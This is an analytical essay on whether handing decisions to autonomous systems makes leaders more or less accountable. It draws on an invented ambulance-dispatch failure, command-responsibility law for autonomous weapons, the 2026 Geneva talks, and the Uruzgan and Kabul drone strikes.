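# Does delegating to autonomous systems make leaders more accountable or less?

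## How blame can move up to leaders or away from them

When an organisation hands decisions to an automated system and the system harms people, somebody usually has to explain what happened. Who that is depends on the law, how the organisation works and the system's autonomy, meaning how far it selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about where the blame goes. It may move up to senior decision-makers, the commanders, ministers, directors and chief executives who approve a system's use and set its limits (concentration), or spread among operators, programmers, suppliers and the machine until no senior person bears a serious consequence (diffusion).

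### An invented failure

Suppose an ambulance service buys software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. For a year, dispatchers confirm every ranking. Then the chief executive, short of staff, signs an order that lets the software downgrade calls without confirmation. Over one weekend, it downgrades calls from eleven people having heart attacks with unusual symptoms, and four of them die.

The dispatcher on duty was the operator. She could reverse any ranking by pressing a button, but she had ninety calls to watch and only a few seconds for each. Her supervisor knew that hardly anyone pressed the button. The programmer chose a training method, and the software then learned its own rules from old calls. The supplier stated in its manual that the software was less accurate for unusual symptoms. The chief executive's board papers included a summary of that manual, which he may or may not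 have read. All five bear some responsibility, and each can blame one of the others.

### What answering involves

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Some philosophers use a weaker notion. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls a person morally answerable if others can intelligibly ask for that person's reasons for acting. Giving those reasons may be enough, even if nobody has the power to impose consequences.

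| Form | Who judges | Usual consequences | In the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A court, after a prosecutor brings charges | Prison, fines | A manslaughter charge |
| Civil | A court, after an injured party sues | Compensation | The families sue the service or the supplier |
| Regulatory | An agency that supervises the trade | Fines, lost licences, bans from a post | A health regulator suspends the software |
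| Disciplinary | An employer or professional body | Reprimand, demotion, dismissal | The service dismisses the dispatcher |
| Political | A parliament, voters or a head of government | Hearings, resignation, lost office | The health minister resigns |

These forms affect different people. In a civil case the organisation or its insurer often pays, so even a very expensive judgment can have no consequences for any leader. But a minister can lose office over a failure for which no court would hold them responsible.

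Criminal and civil courts also look at fault, and the standard they apply often determines whether a leader can be held liable. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, lists intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence as the mental elements that prosecutors may struggle to establish when a weapon's software behaves unpredictably. Definitions vary between legal systems, but roughly, the chief executive acts with intent if he wants callers to die, and with knowledge if he is aware that the software is downgrading heart attacks. He is reckless if he sees a serious risk of that and runs it without good reason, and negligent if he fails to take the care that a reasonable person in his post would take. Under strict liability, his state of mind is irrelevant, and Kiener notes that proof that he took every precaution makes no difference either.

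Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the law treats a person as knowing what they should have known. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter from Cambridge University Press, applies the same idea to moral responsibility. A driver who runs a red light and causes an accident is responsible even if she had never heard of the rule, because knowing it is part of being a driver. Command responsibility, under which a superior can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, often depends on a similar test. A chief executive who did not read a board paper has quite a good defence if a prosecutor must prove that he actually knew what it said, but a poor one if constructive knowledge is enough.

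### The argument for concentration

Without the dispatchers' confirmation, fewer people remain whose choices could explain a death. The decision to deploy the software remains, and someone senior made and signed it in advance, with time to think. The software also logs each ranking, which gives an investigator better evidence than the memories of forty tired dispatchers.

Several writers argue that people can still be held responsible for what autonomous systems do. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, says that in a company that uses AI, the deployer typically has decisive control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Holding people responsible doesn't require anyone to understand every step inside the machine. Killoran and Park (2026),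 in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that full traceability is also rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where responsibility still attaches to people's decisions about design, deployment and governance.

The argument that logs make it easier to hold leaders accountable is weaker than it looks. Kuwali recommends that states require comprehensive records of design, testing, deployment and operation, which would be unnecessary if the technology produced them automatically. A log of rankings is also not evidence of what the chief executive knew, which an investigator would need emails, minutes and warnings to establish.

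A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group shows how such evidence might work. As Killoran and Park recount, families of deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict denied necessary care that physicians had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. If they can prove that, the error rate becomes evidence of what people inside the company knew. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still running in April 2026.

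### The argument for diffusion

UnitedHealth's defence is that nH Predict was a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks options while a person formally decides. Suppliers can use the same defence. The Blog of the APA describes the argument that SafeRent, a tenant-screening tool that disadvantaged minority applicants, only made recommendations. Under both arguments, whoever approved the output is responsible.

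That person may have added very little. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), and a reviewer with seconds per case may have no other evidence. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire but relies on the marking, and Sparrow doubts that we can simply blame the pilot if the marking is wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a similar case, in which a soldier kills the wrong person because a drone gave him faulty information. The chapter suggests that most people would call the soldier responsible, though less so than if he had used a pistol. It isn't obvious that anyone else becomes responsible for the rest.

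Besides the reviewer, many people helped build, sell, test and approve the system. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands: many people contribute to a harm, and nobody can say how to divide the responsibility. The problem existed before AI. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to show that difficulty working out who was responsible for what is easily confused with nobody being responsible. Several people were responsible for the ferry disaster. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further, arguing that the responsibility problem with new AI systems reduces to the problem of many hands or to the agency of groups.

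Kiener thinks AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Kiener holds that both must answer for the crash, even if neither was careless, because each helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against. But a blameless person can answer for it with a short, honest explanation. Everyone at the ambulance service could be answerable in Kiener's sense without anyone losing even a bonus, so having many responsible people is compatible with diffusion of responsibility.

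Complexity also gives leaders deniability: they can credibly say that they did not know of, intend or control what happened. The chief executive can truthfully say that no one could have told him which calls the software would get wrong. Killoran and Park warn that "autonomous decision-making" itself becomes a defence when people treat the AI as the responsible party.

### The responsibility gap

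In the problem of many hands, the responsible people are hard to find. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes no one is responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what it will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

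A machine that keeps learning after delivery breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody ordered the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Better engineering will not remove the problem, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no human meets the conditions of responsibility for a harm because nobody could foresee or control the machine's behaviour. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This is a big concession for questions about leaders, because it moves attention from what the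 machine did to the decision to put it into service.

Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. In his example, an aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may not be to blame, since they may have disclosed the risk and a learning system's choices go beyond what they wrote. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Armed forces preferred to hold the commanding officer responsible, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of stray shells. Unlike shells, though, autonomous weapons choose their targets. Sparrow argues that as autonomy grows, blaming the officer eventually means punishing someone for a decision they did not control, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He thought the weapons of 2007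 had not reached that point and still resembled artillery, for which the officer is responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that losing control creates a gap in responsibility. A driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk, could weigh it and chose to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in the same position. He cannot predict the particular accident, but he knows or should know that such weapons can kill civilians.

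Both sides appeal to the example of child soldiers. Sparrow argues that a child in combat acts beyond the commander's control without being a full moral agent, so responsibility for the killings becomes deeply problematic. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds the officer who armed the child responsible, which seems the more natural reaction, but accepts that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. So a lot depends on how precisely a leader has to foresee a harm. The chief executive could foresee that the software would misjudge some urgent calls, but not this particular cluster of heart attacks. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, he can't avoid responsibility by saying the heart attacks were unforeseeable.

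### The moral crumple zone

The people who answer for a failure are often not the ones who should. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a common case, in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system that they barely controlled. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but this one protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

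One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators, who had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But a pipe had been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

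Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors on that model, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

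Elish studied public perceptions, mainly American ones, not legal liability. The courts eventually reached a different result in the Flight 447 case. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. Each received the maximum fine, €225,000, and both said they would appeal. Legal blame had moved from the pilots up to the organisations, but it had not reached a named executive, and a fine of that size is hardly a serious consequence for the people who run Airbus.

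Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians could detect an overdose only if the patient felt pain, and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. After a sudden, public disaster, the operator is the person everyone can see, so the dispatcher's name would be in Monday's newspapers, while the board paper might surface a year later.

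### Four questions and a baseline

Telling concentration from diffusion in a real case requires establishing who made which decision, who was investigated, who was punished and at what rank, and what defences automation provided or removed. Investigation and punishment need separate answers because a leader can face years of inquiry and keep the job. Rank matters because making the company pay is different from dismissing its chief executive. The question about defences is needed because a leader may escape blame for reasons unrelated to software, such as a good lawyer or a friendly minister.

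Even complete answers prove little unless we know how often leaders were punished for the same kind of harm before automation. If the ambulance service dismisses the dispatcher and keeps the chief executive, that looks like diffusion, but ambulance chiefs may always have kept their jobs when human dispatchers misjudged calls. The fairest comparison is with earlier failures of similar severity in the same kind of institution. It will be rough, because real disasters differ in many ways at once, whereas experiments on blame can change the machine and keep the rest of the story the same. The result also depends on when a case is scored. Flight 447 would have been recorded as two acquittals in 2024, but as two convictions, with appeals announced, by the summer of 2026.

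## Command responsibility when a weapon chooses the target

Command responsibility, a rule that long predates software, can send a superior to prison for crimes he never ordered. It fits autonomous weapons rather badly because courts developed it for generals commanding soldiers, even though it looks like the obvious way to make leaders answer for these weapons.

### From Manila to The Hague

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, shortly before the American landings. Over the following months Japanese troops tortured, raped and murdered civilians across the islands, and the killing was worst in Manila. After the war a US military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control his men. He replied that American attacks had cut his communications, that he was in the mountains far to the north, and that he had no practical control over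 the naval troops who did much of the killing in Manila. The commission sentenced him to death in December 1945.

The US Supreme Court voted six to two not to intervene. The majority held that the law of war obliges a commander to take the measures within his power to control his troops, but it left the commission to weigh the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with knowing about the atrocities. He added that the Americans had wrecked Yamashita's ability to control his army and then condemned him for losing control. The US Army hanged Yamashita in February 1946. The commission had explained its verdict so briefly that lawyers still disagree about whether it convicted him because it thought he must have known about the atrocities or because of his post.

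In 1977, states wrote the duty into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. So some warning must have reached the commander. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read its own similar rule the same way in 2001, in an appeal about the Čelebići prison camp. It held that commanders are not guilty merely because they failed to look for warnings.

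The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, is stricter with soldiers. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable if he knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known". The second test, called constructive knowledge, means that a general can be liable even if nobody told him about the crimes.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

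In an Article 28 case, the prosecutor has to show that another person committed a crime, that this person was the accused's subordinate, and that the accused had effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent the crime or get it punished. A militia leader with no official rank may have effective control, while a general whose orders nobody follows may lack it.

The knowledge test depends on whether the superior is military or civilian. Civilian superiors, such as ministers or company heads, are liable only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The crimes must also concern activities within their effective responsibility and control. If a general and a minister both leave a report of crimes unread, the general may be liable if he should have read it, but the minister probably isn't unless she knew enough about its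 contents to have ignored it deliberately. A politician can still face the military test, because Article 28 applies it to anyone who effectively acts as a military commander.

The superior must also have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to pass the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The last element is causation, because Article 28 covers crimes that happen "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. ICC judges haven't settled how strong the link must be. In 2009 a pre-trial chamber thought it was enough that the failure had increased the risk of the crimes. A stricter court might ask whether the crimes would have happened anyway. Failure to punish is hard to fit under either test because it comes after the crime, unless we treat it as encouraging the next one.

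### Bemba and the remote commander

The leading case on Article 28 concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led a rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 soldiers into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. The soldiers murdered, raped and looted there until March 2003, while Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. On 21 March 2016 the ICC's trial judges convicted him as a person who effectively acted as a military commander. They found that he could communicate with his officers, knew about the crimes and did far too little about them. He had set up inquiries, put a few soldiers on trial for minor looting, warned the troops in a speech and exchanged letters with outside organisations. The judges thought he had done this mainly to protect the movement's image. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

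On 8 June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the criminal acts in the conviction lay outside the charges, and that the trial judges had erred in assessing the measures he took in response to the crimes. It found that they had paid too little attention to how hard it was for Bemba, "as a remote commander", to investigate crimes in a foreign country, and had not properly addressed his claim that he wrote to the Central African authorities asking for an investigation. The majority added that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list what a commander could have done.

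Bemba's distance mattered because a border and a foreign government stood between him and the evidence, so his case does not mean that distance protects commanders in general. An officer who supervises an autonomous weapon from another continent may still be able to watch it by video and recall it. If jamming cuts the link and the weapon flies on, his position is closer to Yamashita's, except that he chose to send the weapon knowing that links fail. The warning about hindsight probably helps such officers more than the remark about remoteness does, because after any bad strike a prosecutor can think of another test that someone should have run.

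### A weapon is not a subordinate

The title of Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) states the basic objection to applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but an autonomous weapon is equipment. It has no intentions, so it can't commit a war crime, and without a crime the superior can't be held responsible for failing to prevent one.

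The remaining elements of command responsibility are also harder to apply to autonomous weapons, some more than others. Commanders control soldiers through obedience and the fear of a court martial. They control a weapon as a user controls a tool, by setting its search area, time limit and type of target, and perhaps by recalling it. That control may be tighter than any general has over a platoon, or there may be almost none once the weapon is choosing between vehicles in a second or two.

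Knowledge is harder to establish when the killing is done by an autonomous weapon. A general may hear that his men are killing prisoners, but he usually hears only an error rate for a weapon. Every weapon fails sometimes, so knowing the rate is not the same as knowing that a crime is about to happen. A commander can still fulfil the duty to prevent crimes, by demanding more tests, shrinking the search area or grounding the weapon, but he cannot fulfil the duty to punish them, because there is nobody to prosecute. Causation is easier to prove than it is with soldiers. When soldiers kill prisoners, their own free choice comes between the general's neglect and the deaths, whereas an autonomous weapon kills because somebody released it.

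Even if Spadaro's objection holds, command responsibility still applies one level up the chain of command. An officer who releases a weapon is a human subordinate, so if the release is a war crime, the officer's own superior can be liable for failing to prevent it or to have it punished.

### The commander's own crime

Command responsibility then depends on whether the officer who released the weapon committed a crime. If he deliberately used it to massacre a village, he is as guilty as if he had used artillery. The question is harder if he saw a serious risk to civilians and used the weapon anyway.

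Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict a commander of a war crime. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, in 2003. The ICC's general rule, in Article 30, is more demanding. The accused must mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have read as virtual certainty. Most reckless commanders would not meet that standard. National courts can instead convict them of manslaughter or military offences such as dereliction of duty, which carry lighter sentences and much less stigma.

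If a commander's soldiers murder civilians, the ICC can convict him because he should have known. If he replaces the soldiers with autonomous weapons and carelessly fails to learn that they will kill civilians, he has probably committed no international crime. Automation therefore removes the lower standard of fault, which was the part of the law most useful against a leader who could plausibly deny knowing about the killings.

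The comparison is slightly biased against machines, because the soldiers in it kill deliberately. Soldiers who honestly mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher commit no war crime, so their commander is not liable under Article 28 either.

### Digital subordinates

One proposal would bring the lower standard back by changing who counts as a subordinate. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders answer for the systems under their control, even highly autonomous ones. They focus mainly on decision-support systems and begin with an imagined one that flags a building as a weapons store. Missiles strike within minutes, and the building turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. Perhaps nobody meant to hit a shelter, but under their approach a prosecutor could presumably ask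 whether the commander should have known that the system made such errors, and what he did about them.

They also propose liability for using "digital co-perpetrators", which means knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer both ideas to strict liability, which other writers have suggested, and think judges can adopt them without a new treaty.

The second idea is easier to defend, because it concerns what a person knew and did. But calling software a digital subordinate doesn't give it a state of mind, so there is still no underlying crime. A court would have to treat the strike as a crime on the ground that it would have been one if a human had intended it. Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy. It is debatable whether that rule also covers forms of liability, but a defence lawyer would certainly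 raise it.

The definition of a commander is also a problem. Scharf and Bazzy would include AI developers, procurement officers, operators and an extended chain of other decision-makers. Convicting a developer need not let a general off, since one person's liability doesn't reduce another's. But effective control means being able to stop a strike on the day, which a developer usually can't do, and in a trial with many commanders, each can blame the others. A narrower definition, limited to people with the power to recall or ground the system, would stay closer to the original doctrine and be more likely to reach somebody senior.

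### Paying without a crime

In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposed that states compensate victims of serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, whether or not any individual committed a crime. In a 2022 article with the same main title, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. A family would have to show that the attack caused their loss, but would not have to prove what a commander intended. She also argues, in *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap* (2022), that the gap is much older than AI, because international law holds no one accountable for ordinary accidents in war. The gap therefore also covers attacks without autonomous weapons, such as the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

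This would be a huge improvement for the families but might change very little for leaders, since the treasury pays and no minister has to resign over the expense. Regular payments would at least create a count of accidents by weapon type, and a minister who kept buying a weapon with many accidents would find it harder to claim ignorance.

Heller doubts that autonomous weapons deserve special suspicion. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that critics compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and acts accordingly. Decades of psychological research suggest that frightened people in danger don't behave this way. If he is right, a force that switched to autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians even if courts convicted fewer officers, and it would be strange to prefer more deaths because someone can be tried for them.

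Heller's argument is hard to apply to command because human errors and software errors are distributed differently. When a soldier panics and makes a mistake, the next soldier may not repeat it, but a fault in target recognition is in every copy of the weapon, and someone senior approved all the copies. So even if the average machine does better than the average soldier, there is more reason to ask what that senior person knew. Heller's argument is a good reason to use the weapons if they work, but not to excuse a commander who had evidence that they didn't.

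### One weapon, four cases

In a hypothetical case, a colonel who reports to a brigadier releases a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. He sends it over a farming district to look for mobile rocket launchers, and the drone itself selects which vehicle to attack. It hits a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills four farm workers.

In the first case, the weapon had passed ordinary tests and a legal review, and nobody had seen this mistake before. The colonel neither intended to kill civilians nor had reason to expect it, so he has committed no crime. The brigadier therefore has no command responsibility, because that requires a crime by a subordinate. If the tests never included farm vehicles, whoever designed or approved them is at fault, but Article 28 is unlikely to apply to them because they had no control over the colonel.

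Suppose the colonel had read in a test report that the software mistakes one pipe lorry in fifty for a launcher, and knew that about twenty such lorries were on the district's roads. If the errors are independent and the drone doesn't find a real launcher first, the chance that it hits a pipe lorry is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Taking that risk is reckless by most standards, and a court that followed the Galić approach might convict him of attacking civilians. The ICC probably would not, because 33% is far below virtual certainty.

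Over ten such flights, however, the chance of at least one wrong hit is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. So the person who approves the whole campaign can be nearly certain that it will include a wrong hit, while the officer behind each flight only risks one. This is a reason to look for responsibility higher in the chain of command, but it isn't a complete argument, because the law of war tolerates some expected civilian deaths, and expecting an accident somewhere in a campaign differs from directing an attack at civilians.

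If the colonel never opened the report, he is not liable under international law for his own act, though a national court might convict him of negligence. If the report had been about soldiers committing murder, showing that he should have known about the crimes could have been enough to hold him liable.

Finally, suppose the first drone has already hit a lorry and the colonel has watched the video. A second drone with the same software is in the air, and he could recall it but doesn't. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The colonel can no longer say the danger was theoretical. A second strike on a lorry carrying pipes would be the strongest case for prosecution, although at the ICC his lawyers could still argue that one error doesn't make the next one certain.

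| Case | The colonel | The brigadier |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary tests | No crime | No command responsibility |
| After a warning he read | Possibly a war crime if recklessness is enough, probably not at the ICC; manslaughter or dereliction of duty at home | Liable only if the release was a crime, and he knew or should have known and failed to act |
| After a warning he never opened | Probably no international crime; perhaps negligence at home | No command responsibility |
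| After a first wrongful strike | Strong case for recklessness, and a better chance of proving knowledge | Same test, but a report of the first strike makes ignorance hard to claim |

Under Crootof's broader scheme, the state would pay the families in every row.

### Who signs in Washington

An American colonel would normally face a US court martial, because the United States is a party to neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, sets its rules for approving autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force.

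The directive also requires senior review of many autonomous weapons, on top of the usual legal review. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, for urgent military need.

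This helps accountability, because an investigator would know whose approval was required and which test results those officials should have had. Yet none of them is in the operational chain of command, which runs from the president through the secretary of defence to the regional commanders. Command responsibility was designed for people who command attacks, not those who approve weapons, so the officials who knew most about the error rate would be the hardest to convict under it. They could still lose their jobs, but the directive itself creates no offence.

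### The Geneva talks

Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Many states want a rule that humans must keep control of such weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. US delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard would hamper their forces against enemies who ignore it. They add that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve the weapons.

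It's a long list, and a court can't tell from it which of them to convict. Another delegation argued, according to a United Nations transcript, that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime. That seems right as a matter of proof, because the less a rule requires a particular officer to understand and supervise, the less a prosecutor can show that he knew or neglected. The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included the principle that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This would rule out blaming the software, but a commander can accept the principle and still deny that he did anything wrong.

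The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It refers to "control and human judgment", wording that the United States accepted and later praised. Türkiye stated for the record that these words create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing session. At the same session, the chair explained that the report defines autonomous weapons by what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If the planners of an attack choose a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group of targets. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects to attack, the system falls within the definition. A state therefore couldn't keep a weapon outside the definition by saying that its autonomous mode was only a secondary function.

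Before the session, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs. A week after the session, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed what still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and how to implement accountability in practice. Both statements are in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. After three years, the group agreed that somebody must be accountable but had not agreed on how to ensure it.

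The Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed launching negotiations on a rulebook, and nearly 100 states supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States was among those that opposed a negotiating mandate. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Campaigners were disappointed, while the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate to begin drafting an instrument as "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Both reactions are fair, because the parties have agreed to draft something but any one of them can block the result. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon before 2028 will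 answer, if at all, under existing law.

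## Drone strikes in Afghanistan and after

Each armed drone that the United States used in Afghanistan had a pilot and a camera operator, who flew it from the ground, often on another continent. Analysts elsewhere watched the same video, and an officer decided whether to attack. Because people chose every target, machine autonomy cannot be the reason if senior leaders escaped blame for these strikes. The strikes are therefore a useful baseline for judging how more automated weapons change leaders' accountability.

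### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. Intercepted messages suggested that insurgents were massing to attack them. Seven miles away, three vehicles were carrying about 30 civilians. A Predator drone crew at Creech Air Force Base, near Las Vegas, followed the convoy for three and a half hours. The ground commander could not see the convoy and relied on what the crew told him.

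The Predator crew led the commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents, although two children had been visible near them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). A transcript that became public in 2011 shows the crew disputing an analyst's report of a child, who was later described over the radio as an "adolescent". Two command posts failed to check the crew's reports properly. The commander concluded that the convoy was trying to outflank him, and a Kiowa helicopter attacked it with missiles and rockets. The Predator also had missiles but did not fire. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. Up to 23 people died and 12 were hurt.

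The command posts then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. According to Stars and Stripes, the special operations headquarters in Afghanistan at first refused to report them, even though drone video showed women and children at the scene.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in the country, had a two-star general investigate. The investigator called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and criticised the command posts, but credited the ground commander with patience. McChrystal then reprimanded four officers, including leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010). A brigade has several thousand soldiers and is usually led by a colonel. These were administrative penalties and did not lead to any courts martial, though the Los Angeles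 Times observed that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew separately.

So the blame reached people well above those who misread the video, but not the generals. McChrystal apologised to the Afghan people but was not removed from command over the strike. He lost his command a month after the reprimands, over a magazine article in which his staff mocked civilian leaders.

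### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later a strike cell in Qatar, a team that combined drone video with other intelligence, was trying to stop the next attack and had a tip about a white Toyota Corolla. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how the cell wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker driving such a car, as a threat and followed him around the city. Over about eight hours, the cell came to see his ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing, and it mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives.

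Commanders could order the strike without asking the White House. When Ahmadi reached home, a drone fired a Hellfire missile into the courtyard. It killed him and nine others, including three of his children. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group (CIVIC 2021).

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". New York Times reporters then reconstructed Ahmadi's day and found no bomb. At a briefing on 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, admitted the mistake and said he was fully responsible for it (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

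The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, review the strike. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that Said found no violation of law and no negligence, and called the strike "an honest mistake". Footage from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. Said attributed the deaths to an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He recommended no discipline but "didn't eliminate the possibility of accountability", the Washington Examiner's *Austin signs off on investigation finding nothing illegal in botched Afghanistan strike* reports, and commanders could still punish someone.

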